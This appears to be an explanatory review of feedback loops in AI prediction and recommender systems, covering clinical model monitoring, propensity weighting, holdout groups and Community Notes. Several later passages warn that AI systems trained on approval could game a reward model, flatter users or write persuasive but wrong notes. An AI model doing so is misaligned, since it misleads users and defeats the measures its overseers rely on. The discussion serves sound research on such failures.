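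Seeing an AI's output can also make readings more accurate. In MASAI, a Swedish screening trial covered in the same review, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, which provide evidence about what readers missed, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. A hospital could also check its AI against later diagnoses, or have radiologists record their own reading before they see the AI's.

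Researchers can create the same circularity without influencing anyone's judgment. In *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025) criticise a study by Ndiaye and colleagues, who compared commercial AI software with 11 veterinary radiologists and concluded that the software performed almost as well as the best radiologist. Ndiaye and colleagues decided whether each finding on the X-rays of 40 dogs and ten cats was normal by taking the median opinion of the radiologists and the AI itself.

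If four radiologists split evenly, for example, the AI's vote would decide the answer, and the AI would be correct by definition. The AI's vote could decide only close cases, and Joslyn and colleagues don't estimate how many there were. But the study also used agreement among the radiologists and the AI to decide which cases were ambiguous, so the AI helped define the ambiguous cases on which it was tested. Accuracy also looked better because about 84% of findings were normal, so a program that called everything normal would have been right about 84% of the time. The AI detected 69% of the abnormal findings.

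### Monitoring models that change outcomes

A hospital that sees a deployed model's accuracy fall needs to know whether the model is failing or preventing illness. One way to find out whether predictions affect outcomes at all is to assign them at random and compare what happens. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, calculated how many cases this would take. If a share *α*₀ of people have the outcome after one prediction and *α*₁ after the other, the minimum number in each group at the usual 5% significance level is

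*N* = 3.841 × [2(*α*₀ + *α*₁) − (*α*₀ + *α*₁)²] / [2(*α*₀ − *α*₁)²]

In the infection example, a test on high-risk patients alone would compare risks of 10% and 40% and need 16 people per group. If the hospital instead flagged people at random from all 1,000 patients, and the treatment did nothing for those at low risk, the test would compare 10% with 13% and need about 870 per group. Even with 870 per group, it would find the effect only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly twice as many people.

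Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for situations with too few cases to reveal an effect. Their basic test assumes that a prediction affects everyone in the same way. Hospitals usually have to rely on ordinary records because random predictions could harm patients.

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation. None was retrained or had its threshold changed during the study. All four performed differently than they had in validation. Calibration drifted consistently, often before any detectable fall in discrimination. The decline was more closely associated with missing or late data than with changes in patient mix.

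Missing and delayed inputs are useful warning signs because a hospital can see them immediately, while outcomes may take time to reach the records. They also don't depend on whether treatment prevented an illness. But they show only that something is wrong with a model's input data, not whether its advice helps. The drift in calibration is harder to interpret, since a model that prompts effective treatment should lose calibration too. Kopanitsa studied how the systems performed and did not measure their effect on patients' health.

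In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) try to distinguish a model's errors from warnings that helped doctors prevent the predicted outcome. To show how misleading uncorrected records could be, they first took a published model that warns when patients on general wards are deteriorating. They altered the records to simulate doctors treating more of the patients it flagged and preventing some of the bad outcomes. As both the treatment rate and the treatment's effectiveness approached 100%, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the predictions had not changed. An AUC below 0.5 means that patients with higher risk scores tended to do better than those with lower ones.

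Adding treatment to the model as an input may not solve the problem. Doctors tend to treat sicker patients, so an ordinary model may associate treatment with higher risk. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many people would have fallen ill if the hospital had not used the model.

In the infection example, the method starts with the effect of treatment, which lowered the risk of 100 flagged patients by 30 percentage points and so prevented 30 illnesses. Without treatment, there would have been 130 illnesses instead of the 100 recorded. The model could affect only flagged patients, so the 90 illnesses among the others would have happened anyway. The other 40 would have been among the 100 flagged patients, so their original risk was 40%.

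As a formula, the share of flagged patients who would have fallen ill is

P(*D* | *A*) − CE(*M*) / P(*A*)

P(*D* | *A*) is the recorded share of flagged patients who fell ill, P(*A*) is the share of all patients whom the model flagged, and CE(*M*) is the model's effect on the overall illness rate. The hospital estimates CE(*M*) by multiplying the average effect of treatment among treated patients by the share of patients treated, then subtracting the same product for the period before deployment. Here CE(*M*) is (−0.3 × 0.1) − 0 = −0.03, so the corrected share is 0.1 + 0.03/0.1 = 0.4. The table shows what the correction recovers.

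| Measure | First year | Second year, as recorded | Second year, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who fell ill | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Ill patients whom the model had flagged | 31% | 10% | 31% |
| Healthy patients whom it had not flagged | 93% | 90% | 93% |

Ansari and colleagues tested the method on a million simulated patients and 100 simulated doctors, varying how strongly alerts influenced treatment. When the treatment rate rose by 16 percentage points, the recorded share of ill patients the model had flagged was about 40% too low in relative terms, and the recorded share of flagged patients who fell ill was about 65% too low. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values in four scenarios, including one where something else new, such as a lab test, also led doctors to treat more people.

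The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. If the hospital in the infection example thought treatment lowered risk by 35 points instead of 30, it would estimate the flagged patients' original risk at 45% instead of 40%. The error matters less when a model changes who receives treatment but not how many people do. In an intensive care unit that is always full, for instance, the same error would occur before and after deployment, so it would largely cancel out.

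The simulated doctors didn't use any information missing from the records, so the tests left out the kind of hidden difference between patients that most threatens the method. Real doctors may treat someone because the patient looks unwell in a way the records don't capture, which would make the treatment seem less effective than it is. The method also assumes that the model influences doctors only through its alerts, and it covers only yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient or hospital visit.

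The infection example also shows how hard it can be to estimate a treatment's effect from a hospital's own records. The hospital treated none of its high-risk patients in the first year and all of them in the second. It could attribute the whole 30-point drop to treatment only if nothing else that affected infections had changed between the two years. A randomised trial would give a better estimate, provided its patients were similar to the hospital's.

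## How far can recorded data be corrected?

To correct a hospital's records, Ansari and colleagues had to estimate how much the model had changed the outcomes. Correcting a recommender system's log also requires knowing how the system shaped it. Engineers may not even know whether a loop exists on a large service where many models feed into one another.

### Detecting a loop by adding noise

*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a search engine whose classifier has learned that news pages get many clicks. If the engine features the pages it classifies as news, they get more clicks and look even more like news the next day. But the predictions for a page on two successive days would be strongly correlated even without a loop, because it is the same page, so the correlation can't reveal the loop.

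Their method adds a small random amount to each prediction before the system uses it, then checks whether the next prediction for the same item moves with it. The random amount has no connection to anything else, so any such movement must come from feedback. In the simplest case, the next prediction rises by *β* for each unit added. Engineers can estimate *β* by regression, with a standard error of about

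*s* / (*v*√*n*)

where *s* is the natural standard deviation of the next predictions, *v* is the standard deviation of the added noise, and *n* is the number of predictions.

Suppose the sleep app predicts each person's chance of giving a thumbs-up. The predictions have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the app adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 points to 10,000 of them. The standard error of *β* is 10/(2 × 100) = 0.05. The app would easily detect a loop that carries a fifth of each change into the next prediction, but could miss one that carries a twentieth. Halving the noise would double the standard error. Engineers can make the estimate more precise by using the current prediction to forecast the next one, then subtracting that forecast before estimating *β*.

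Wager and colleagues wanted an early warning system for feedback in a search engine classifier that engineers were about to connect more closely to other models. In a pilot study, they took about 100,000 historical records, fitted the classifier on half, and used the other half to simulate five periods with artificial feedback. Half a dozen rules created this feedback by raising some of the classifier's inputs after a positive prediction. The method recovered the feedback's general shape, even though the rules broke its assumption that feedback simply adds an amount to the next prediction. The pilot shows that the method can work on realistic data, but it didn't test whether the search engine had a real feedback loop.

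Detecting a loop also doesn't show whether it is harmful. In the sleep app, *β* would be positive whether a badge drew insincere thumbs-up or made the tip work better. The method compares successive predictions for the same item from a fixed model, so it could miss a loop in which responses to one tip change the predictions for other tips after retraining.

### Looking for a recommender's influence in old ratings

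In *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017) tried to measure a recommender's influence from a single table of undated ratings, without an experiment. Because any one rating could reflect a person's own taste or the recommender's influence, they relied on strong assumptions: that the recommender fills gaps in the table using similarities between items, that people accept its suggestions with a constant probability, and that its influence stays limited.

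Under these assumptions, the loop exaggerates the strongest patterns in the ratings. A pattern of true strength *σ* (a singular value of the adjusted rating table) appears with strength *σ*/(1 − *ασ*²), where *α* is the strength of the feedback (at most 1). If *α* is 1, a pattern of strength 0.1 hardly changes, but one of strength 0.9 appears as 4.7. The method reverses this calculation, then uses the differences between the original and corrected ratings to estimate what share of the ratings the recommender affected.

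The estimates were 4% and 5% for two sets of joke ratings collected without a recommender, and 11% and 15% for the versions of Salganik and colleagues' music experiment with weaker and stronger social influence. They were 27% for Netflix and between 28% and 38% for three sets of MovieLens ratings. This order is plausible, but the researchers were surprised that the estimates for beer and wine ratings were between 15% and 22%, compared with 12% for fine foods. They suggest that qualities such as a wine's age or a beer's strength might explain the difference. If so, the method can mistake shared tastes for the influence of a recommender.

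### Inverse propensity weighting

An operator who recorded the propensities has much less to guess. In the original sleep example, the app showed tip A to 900 of 1,000 similar users and tip B to 100. If it chose them at random, each user had a 0.9 probability of seeing A and a 0.1 probability of seeing B. Inverse propensity weighting divides the thumbs-up by these probabilities:

- tip A: 450/0.9 = 500
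- tip B: 60/0.1 = 600

These are estimates of how many thumbs-up each tip would have received if all 1,000 users had seen it, and B's is higher. The method works because a user who would like B has a one in ten chance of seeing it, and counts as ten people if they do. On average, that user contributes 0.1 × 10 = 1 to the total. *Recommendations as Treatments* proves that the same reasoning holds when every combination of user and item has its own propensity, as long as none is zero. Stratified evaluation is a coarser correction that uses only two exposure groups. The weighted training that Si proposed for A/B tests applies a similar idea to training data.

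The correction makes the result less precise. With 100 showings and a 60% success rate, the number of thumbs-up for B has a standard error of √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 4.9. Dividing by 0.1 raises this to 49. A's standard error is only 17 because it was shown 900 times. A would have the higher estimate in about 3% of such logs. If the app had shown B to only ten people, B's standard error would be 155, and A would have the higher estimate about a quarter of the time.

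The number of people who see B can also vary by chance. If 110 people see it and 66 like it, the basic formula gives 66/0.1 = 660. A self-normalised version divides the weighted thumbs-up by the sum of the weights, which gives 660/1,100, or 60% again. This version usually varies less from sample to sample but has a small bias.

*Recommendations as Treatments* tested both versions on a completed table of film ratings. The researchers revealed about 5% of the table, mostly high ratings. One set of predictions wrongly turned some 1-star ratings into 5s, and another turned the same number of 4-star ratings into 5s. The true average error was 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second. The ordinary test estimated these errors as 0.011 and 0.173, ranking the worse predictions as better, because few of the 1-star ratings had been revealed. The weighted estimates matched the true errors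 on average.

In that test the researchers knew the propensities. If the sleep app wrongly recorded them as 0.88 for A and 0.12 for B, the estimates would be 511 and 500, and the worse tip would again score higher. When users choose what to rate, the operator has to estimate propensities and could easily be off by this much.

Estimated propensities can still help. In the same paper, weighting the Yahoo song ratings used to train a model cut its mean squared error on randomly chosen songs from 1.891 to 0.989. On the Coat data, weighting cut the error from 1.202 to 1.093. But the researchers estimated the Yahoo propensities using some of the ratings of randomly chosen songs, and most services don't have ratings like these. Jadidinejad and colleagues got no significant gain from propensities based only on rating counts.

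### Clipping and doubly robust estimates

An operator can make the estimates steadier by clipping, which means setting a maximum weight. With a maximum of 9, the estimate for B is 60 × 9 = 540 and its standard error is 44. With a maximum of 5, the standard error falls to about 25, but the estimate falls to 300, well below A's 500. Clipping therefore restores some of popular advice's advantage, which weighting was meant to remove. It makes most sense when a few records have weights so large that they would otherwise determine the result. *Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest* (2026) describes a production system that leaves records with extreme weights out of part of its training.

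Another approach is to predict the missing responses with a model. This gives steadier estimates, but they are wrong if the model is wrong. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, combine the two approaches. Their estimate starts with the model's predictions for everyone, then uses the recorded responses to correct them:

estimate = sum of predictions + sum of [(actual response − prediction) / propensity]

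The second sum covers only people who saw the tip. Suppose a model predicts that 55% of 1,000 users, or 550, would like tip B. For the 100 who saw it, the model's prediction was 55 thumbs-up, and the app recorded 60. Dividing the extra five by 0.1, the share of users who saw the tip, gives 50, so the corrected estimate is 600.

The table shows what happens to the estimate for B when the prediction, the propensity or both are wrong.

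| Method | Propensity recorded as 0.10 (correct) | Propensity recorded as 0.12 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting alone | 600 | 500 |
| Model alone, predicting 55% (wrong) | 550 | 550 |
| Doubly robust, predicting 60% (correct) | 600 | 600 |
| Doubly robust, predicting 55% (wrong) | 600 | 592 |

If the model is right, the differences between actual and predicted responses average out to zero, so wrong weights add no error on average. If the propensities are right, the correction cancels the model's error on average. When both are slightly wrong, as in the last row, the remaining error can be small, but it may be large if both are badly wrong. Dudík and colleagues also assume that engineers train the model on separate records from those used for the correction.

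The method reduces variance if the model's predictions distinguish between users. Suppose half the users have a 90% chance of liking B and half have a 30% chance. If the model predicts each user's chance correctly, the weights have less error to correct, and the standard error for B falls from 49 to about 40. The estimate still depends heavily on the 100 people who saw the tip.

### Correcting every round of retraining

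A system that keeps learning changes its propensities each time it retrains. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, developed a correction for this called causal adjustment for feedback loops. It has four steps:

1. Map how each round of ratings changes the system's estimates of people's tastes and, through them, its next recommendations.
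2. Define the goal as the ratings people would give if someone set the recommendations from outside, without using earlier ratings.
3. Weight each rating by the inverse of its propensity at the time, given what the system had then inferred about people's tastes. The loop passes only through those inferences, and the system can record the propensities as it makes its recommendations.
4. Allow for items that the system can't show again. Many services never recommend the same thing to someone twice, so its propensity drops to zero after the first showing. The method then uses the earlier rating in place of the ones it can no longer collect.

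When the system recommends one new item to one user at a time, the weight on a rating is

*w* = *N*/(*N* − *s*) × [*t* − *s* + (*N* − *t*)/((*N* − *s* + 1)*P*)]

Here *N* is the number of possible user-item pairs, *s* is the round in which the system made the recommendation, *P* is its propensity in that round, and *t* is the current round.

For example, one person might try ten tips, one each night. On the first night the app chooses tip A with a probability of 30%, compared with 10% under random choice. After that night, A's rating gets a third of the weight it would have had under random choice. After five nights it gets 63% of that weight, and after ten nights it gets full weight. By then the person has tried every tip, so it no longer matters which ones the app was more likely to choose early.

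Krauth and colleagues tested the method only in simulations. In two environments, one based on the simulation by Chaney and colleagues and one on MovieLens ratings, it predicted ratings and ranked items more accurately than the same model without the adjustment. A model that learned from randomly chosen items still did better in most cases.

They also compared it with earlier corrections in a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items. The models learned from 20 ratings per user, and the researchers tested them on another 20 chosen at random. The mean squared error was 2.001 with no correction, 1.896 with the best earlier method and 1.818 with the new one, which is about 9% lower than with no correction. The simulated bias was fairly mild, because the recommender was only ten times as likely to show one of a user's top 100 items as any other unseen item. A service that almost always shows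 the top few would produce much larger weights.

The adjustment made users' recommendations less alike in the MovieLens environment but more alike in the other environment. Learning from random items also made them more alike in that second environment, so the feedback loop can't have been the main cause of the similarity there.

The proof requires three assumptions. First, recommending an item to one person must not affect other people's ratings, or ratings of other items, in the same round. Second, people must respond to an item in the same way whenever they see it. Third, the system must have had some chance of recommending each item to each user at some point. The second assumption fails if people tire of an item or rate it more generously because its reputation has grown.

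### What weighting can't recover

If the app had shown tip A to everyone, tip B would have no thumbs-up and a propensity of zero, and 0/0 is undefined. In practice, the usual formula adds up only the recorded responses, so it counts the missing ones as zero. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) proves that this underestimates a new system by the full value of the choices that the old one never made. A system that recommended B to everyone would score zero, even though it would help 600 people.

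*Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions* (2026) distinguishes between options that the old system never showed to certain users and those it never showed to anyone. If the app had shown B only to day workers, a model could use their responses to guess how shift workers would respond, though the guess might be wrong. If the app had never shown B to anyone, the model would have no responses to learn from. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) addresses the same gap. Tanaka and colleagues describe this approach as borrowing records from elsewhere, such as other countries or hospitals, but say that such records are rarely available.

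Their own method helps when the old system always showed the same list in the same order. Users don't always click the same items, and the method uses this variation in place of randomness in the system. In one of their examples, the old system gives an item a 20% chance of a click and the new system would give it 48%. The method therefore multiplies each recorded benefit that followed a click on that item by 0.48/0.20 = 2.4.

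The method assumes that the benefit after a click doesn't depend on what else was on the list. In simulations with fixed lists, it had smaller errors than three standard weighting methods. It also did better in a test based on KuaiRec videos, but some bias remained because the old system showed only six of the ten videos. The method can therefore help with a tip that was always at the bottom of the list, but not with one that was never on it.

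Weighting also can't fix a rating that measures enjoyment instead of benefit. In the earlier example of the warm bath and the strict schedule, perfect weighting gives 630/0.9 = 700 thumbs-up for the bath and 40/0.1 = 400 for the schedule. Those totals are the correct number of people out of 1,000 who would have liked each one, but the schedule would have helped more of them.

Weighting also cannot remove the extra thumbs-up that a badge attracts. At best, it reproduces the result that an experiment with randomly chosen tips would have given, including any misleading ratings.

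### How thoroughly have researchers tested these methods?

Stoecker and colleagues reviewed studies that tested ways of reducing bias while the model kept updating, either in repeated simulations or on live users. They screened 347 papers and kept 24, published between 2019 and 2025. Of these, 14 used only simulations, seven used only live A/B tests, and three used both. Five of the 24 relied on reweighting, and two of those included a live test.

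These counts don't show how common such tests are, because the review excluded papers without them. Using an earlier survey, Stoecker and colleagues estimate that this requirement excludes about 90% of research in the field. The lack of such tests matters because, as they note, simulations with many rounds of retraining have shown that a correction can work at first and fail later.

Even the live tests provide little evidence of whether advice helped people. Thirteen of the 24 studies measured only performance, most often through click rates or ranking accuracy. Four measured only fairness, for example with the Gini coefficient, and seven measured both.

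One of the largest live tests of a newer method comes from Spotify. Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation*, try to stop a model from learning shortcuts that the old recommender created. For example, suppose the sleep app had sent short tips mainly to people who already slept fairly well. A model trained on its log might conclude that short tips work better. The new method trains the model to maximise

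*I*(*g*(*T*); *Y* | *Z*) − *λI*(*g*(*T*); *Z*)

*T* is the item, *g*(*T*) is the model's internal description of it, *Y* is the response, and *Z* is the information the system has about the user. *I* measures how much information one thing gives about another. The first term rewards a description that helps predict the response when *Z* is already known. The second penalises a description that reveals which kind of user received the item, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty.

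The researchers first tested this on real user and video features from KuaiRand, with simulated clicks and an artificial shortcut. When they removed the link between the shortcut and users' features, the ordinary model's AUC fell from 0.725 to 0.691, while the new model's stayed at about 0.72. Inverse propensity weighting was also stable but scored lower, at 0.708, even though the researchers gave it the exact probabilities. They attribute the lower score to large weights, which made it rely on fewer records.

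In a two-week A/B test with millions of Spotify users, the new model increased the number of tracks played by 0.75% and listening time by 0.50%, and reduced skips by 0.61%. The 95% intervals for all three changes exclude zero. The two models had performed about equally well on recorded data before the live test, so Spotify could not have chosen the better one from its logs alone. The method can't remove distortions caused by things the system doesn't record, and the test measured engagement for too short a time to show the effects of many rounds of retraining.

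## When is it worth randomising or withholding advice?

Correcting a log can't supply responses that nobody gave. An operator can collect them by showing some suggestions at random or withholding advice from a holdout group. The operator can also judge advice by an outcome that doesn't depend on how users reacted to it. Each option has drawbacks and fixes a different problem.

### The price of a random tip

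Suppose the sleep app has 1,000 users a day and normally shows them all the tip it considers best. To check that choice, it gives 5% of them, or 50 people a day, tip A or tip B at random. The number of random showings each tip needs is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the tips' success rates. The factor 7.85 gives the app an 80% chance of detecting a real difference in a two-sided test at the 5% significance level. For rates of 50% and 60%, *n* is 385. At 25 random showings of each tip a day, that takes about 15 days.

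If the app already favours B, the test gives 385 people the worse tip, and about 38 fewer people sleep better. If the app keeps recommending A, switching to B helps 100 more people sleep better every day. An operator who expects to use the result for only 30 days should therefore run the test even if there is a 2% chance that the current tip is the worse one.

Statistical significance is also a stricter standard than this choice requires. After two days, when each tip has been shown 50 times, an operator who picked the tip with the better record would choose correctly about 84% of the time.

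Randomising is less worthwhile when tips differ little in effect or when there are many of them. Distinguishing a tip that helps 52% of people from one that helps 50% takes about 9,800 showings of each, or more than a year at the same pace, and switching to the better tip would help only 20 more people each day. If the app had 18 more tips that each helped 20% of people, giving all 20 tips 385 random showings would take 154 days, and about 2,800 fewer people would sleep better than if everyone shown a random tip had received B. The operator could randomise only among tips that look promising, but then the log would still contain no evidence about a good tip that looked bad.

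If B is the better tip, continuing the random showings after the test leads to two or three fewer successes a day. But they make it possible to detect if a tip stops working, and they keep each tip's propensity at 2.5% or higher, so inverse propensity weighting can still be used.

### What exploration costs on live services

There is little evidence from deployed systems, and most of it concerns short videos. If the gap that Zhang and colleagues found between recommended and random videos (34% watched compared with 13%) held generally, replacing one video in 100 with a random one would reduce the average share watched by about 0.6%.

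Su and colleagues found that exploration helped more videos succeed. But the exploration wasn't purely random, and the two results use different measures, so nobody can subtract the harm from the benefit. Neither study tested whether viewers were better off.

Experimenting with advice can do more harm than experimenting with entertainment, because an ineffective sleep tip may waste weeks while a dull video wastes only a minute. Random assignment is easiest to justify when every option is acceptable and nobody knows which is best, a state that medical researchers call equipoise.

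### Choosing the size of a holdout group

Showing tips at random lets the app's developers compare one tip with another, but they need a holdout group that gets no tip to see how many users would improve without one. If 45% of users would have slept better within a month anyway, tip A's 50% success rate means it helped only an additional five percentage points of users.

Hospitals can also use a holdout group to retrain a model. Doctors treat these patients without seeing their risk scores, and the hospital trains the next version only on those patients' records. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, work out how many patients to include. The group must be large enough to train a good model for everyone else, but every patient in it goes without the benefit of the score.

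In the infection example, 100 of 1,000 patients have a 40% risk of illness, which treatment cuts to 10%. The hospital withholds the model's advice for a random share of all patients for one year, then retrains the model. Suppose the new model stops flagging high-risk patients if 10% or fewer of the high-risk patients in the holdout group fell ill. Wrongly failing to flag them causes 30 extra illnesses in each year the hospital uses the new model.

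| Share held out | Extra illnesses in the holdout group | Chance of a bad model | Total expected loss, model used for one year | Total expected loss, model used for five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6 | 36% | 11.4 | 54.6 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 7.8% | 3.8 | 13.2 |
| 10% | 3 | 4.6% | 4.4 | 10.0 |
| 20% | 6 | 0.4% | 6.1 | 6.5 |

Of these sizes, 5% is best if the model will last one year and 20% if it will last five, because more future patients depend on a model that lasts longer.

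Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues express the total cost as

*k*₁*n* + *k*₂(*n*)(*N* − *n*)

Here *N* is the total number of patients, *n* is the number held out, *k*₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and *k*₂(*n*) is the average cost for a patient with a score trained on *n* people. The best *n* minimises this total. If doubling the training data halves the model's squared error, the best *n* grows with the square root of *N*, so a population 100 times larger needs a holdout group only ten times larger.

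They applied the method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure in pregnancy. Aspirin lowers the risk but has slight risks itself, so doctors don't give it to everyone. For a region with 400,000 pregnancies between updates, one algorithm estimated the best holdout size as 10,271 and another as 13,313, both about 3% of the total. The expected number of cases was 8,172 with the smaller group and 8,164 with the larger. They advise erring on the large side, because harm can rise faster when the group is too small than when it is too large.

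On these figures, the smaller group would have about 17 to 32 more cases than if its members had received scores, while the score would prevent roughly 630 to 1,230 cases among everyone else. The ranges are wide because the paper gives two values for the rate without a score, 2.2% and 2.35%. The benefit may also be overstated, because the paper describes aspirin as lowering the risk to 63% of its untreated level but uses a formula that lowers it to 37%. The researchers had to use synthetic data to estimate how the score improves with more training records.

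A holdout group chosen for retraining may also be too small to show whether the score helps. With 10,271 people, the group's rate of pre-eclampsia has a standard error of about 0.15 percentage points, and the expected difference is only 0.16 to 0.32 points.

### Is it fair to withhold a useful score?

*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) describes the ethical conflict. Two of its five authors had also helped develop the method for choosing a holdout size.

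Withholding a score from some patients can be justified because retraining without such a holdout group can make the score worse for everyone. Patients in the group can still receive any treatment, and their doctors can still use their own judgment. Choosing the group at random avoids placing the burden of going without the score on any particular race or gender.

The case against withholding advice is that doctors have a duty to the patient in front of them, including a duty to consider useful information. Patients who lose that information bear a risk mainly for the benefit of others, and if they are selected at random, they haven't agreed to it. British hospitals don't need a patient's consent to use a risk score, but Chislett and colleagues think withholding one may ethically require consent.

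If a hospital asks patients for consent, those who volunteer may differ from the rest, so a model trained on them could work badly for groups that rarely volunteer. There may also be too few volunteers, and their consent wouldn't justify exposing them to serious harm. A hospital system could instead withhold the score from whole hospitals or districts chosen at random. Each doctor would then treat all patients by the same standard, but care would depend on where people lived, and the chosen places might not represent the country.

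Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that going without a holdout group is often unethical, because the alternatives lead to worse outcomes. They prove that, under their assumptions, never updating a score or retraining it on everyone eventually leads to greater losses than using a holdout group. The proof assumes that patients' risks change over time and that more accurate scores lead to better care. It also assumes that the hospital can't work out from its records what would have happened without the score.

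Some hospitals may not need to randomise or withhold the score. A hospital with good treatment records may be able to correct for the score's influence, as Ansari and colleagues propose, but many British hospitals don't record treatments in enough detail. Training only on patients who received a score but no treatment wouldn't work, because doctors left them untreated partly because of the score. A hospital could also specify which treatment each score should trigger. This would make the score's effect easier to model, but it would give doctors less freedom to decide and bring the score under UK medical device rules. If risks change slowly, keeping the old score may be good enough.

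The ethical case for withholding is strongest when the harm is minor, as with tooth decay, or when nobody has shown that the score helps patients, and weakest when a missed warning could kill someone. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that a hospital must settle for a less accurate score when no patient can go without one.

### Measuring benefit separately from the reaction

Showing advice at random or keeping a holdout group doesn't help much if the operator still counts a thumbs-up from someone who merely enjoyed the advice as a success. The operator needs a measure closer to the benefit people wanted.

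**Delayed surveys** are fairly cheap and let people report what happened after they tried the advice. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) notes that users may at first rate an answer highly even if it harms them later. But if one user in five answers a survey sent a month later, the sleep app must show each tip to 1,925 people to get 385 answers. People who slept better may also be more likely to reply.

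**Measured results**, such as sleep recordings or hospital records, don't depend on whether people liked the advice. They can take as long as surveys and cost more to collect, and they also contain errors. Suppose a sleep tracker correctly identifies whether someone slept better 80% of the time. True success rates of 60% and 50% would then appear as 56% and 50%, and the test would need about 1,080 people per tip instead of 385. The operator would still need a randomised comparison to know whether the advice caused the improvement.

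**Expert review** can be much faster because experts judge the advice without waiting for results. They can also assess advice that no user has seen. But their time is expensive, so they can check only a sample, and they can all make the same mistake. For example, the Japanese doctors who most often recommended sleep hygiene education might have rated it above sleep restriction.

An operator could collect ratings from everyone and one of these measures from a smaller random sample. It could then check whether both rank the competing tips the same way. This matters because, as the warm bath example showed, a thumbs-up can be a good sign of better sleep for each tip even when the worse tip gets better ratings.

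### Advice for intelligence analysts

In *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You*, Stray (2023) considers how to do this for software that selects reports for intelligence analysts. A US research laboratory had challenged researchers to produce an automatic daily briefing tailored to each worker. The software would have to choose relevant reports without a search query. If it learned relevance from clicks, it could keep supplying reports that fitted what an analyst already believed.

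Intelligence work adds a slower feedback loop, because analysts' conclusions influence what their agencies collect next. If the software makes one threat look important, an agency may gather more information about it and less about others. The extra information could then make the threat look even more important.

Stray doubts that user settings would solve the problem, because few people adjust them and analysts would first have to notice a bias that may have shaped their own beliefs. Stray mainly proposes that people score a sample of the software's output on an established scale of analytic quality, such as the one US intelligence agencies use to check reports against their official standards. Developers would compare these scores in an A/B test before launching a change, and keep collecting them afterwards.

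Because expert scores are scarce, developers could also train a model to predict them and use its predictions to rank new reports. YouTube and Facebook do something similar with survey answers. This lets a few expert scores benefit many users, but it creates another reward model, and the software could learn to score well on it without improving its advice. Developers would need to keep some fresh expert scores out of training to detect that.

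It is also unclear what the experts should score. Every report in a briefing might be sound even if the selection left out all the contrary evidence. Stray suggests that judging a whole set of reports may be more useful than judging each one separately. Reviewers would probably also need to see some of the reports that the software rejected. Stray doesn't test any of this, and acknowledges that human feedback could at best make the system as unbiased as a careful analyst.

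### Approval from people who usually disagree

An operator can also change whose approval counts. In the Community Notes programme on the social network X, volunteers write notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. Researchers call this bridging-based ranking.

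Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, explain the formula at its core:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

*μ* is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and *i*ᵤ is how generous a particular rater is. *f*ᵤ represents the rater's viewpoint and *f*ₙ the note's slant, so their product is high when the two match. *i*ₙ is the note's appeal after accounting for viewpoint, and X uses it as the note's score.

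Suppose 900 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 100 have a viewpoint of −1, *μ* is 0.5, and all raters are equally generous. Everyone in the larger camp finds note P helpful and nobody in the smaller camp does, so it has 90% approval. Note Q has 80% approval in both camps. A simple average ranks P first. The formula attributes P's ratings entirely to its slant, so P scores 0 and Q scores 0.3.

Bridging protects against a majority that rewards its own side, but not against a preference that both sides share. If every group of users enjoys a warm bath more than a strict sleep schedule, bridging will still favour the bath. It could also reward a chatbot for flattery that people of all political views enjoy.

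### AI notes trained on raters' approval

Li and colleagues propose training AI note writers on this feedback. A reward model would predict how different kinds of raters would respond to a draft, estimate its score, and reward the writer for a high one. Only humans would decide which notes appear. The researchers, three of whom work on Community Notes, warn that an AI could learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong. They also suggest rewarding some experimentation, because the AI's notes might otherwise converge on one bland style.

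X admitted its first AI writer to Community Notes in September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the largest AI writer, which their own company runs, in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. In June 2026 it produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed widely, while using only 22% of volunteers' ratings.

Raters' past choices influence almost every step. One model selects posts that are likely to get a successful note. A version of the chatbot Grok, trained on what raters previously found helpful, drafts the notes, and other models reject drafts that seem unlikely to win approval. After submission, another model deletes notes with poor early ratings, sometimes after only three, although a note needs about ten ratings to succeed. A good note can therefore be permanently deleted because its first few raters happened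 to dislike it.

Selecting posts also leaves out some on which human-written notes succeeded. In the largest feed available to AI writers, the model selected only 17% of posts. The full feed included 73.4% of the posts on which a human-written note succeeded, but the selected posts included 55.8%.

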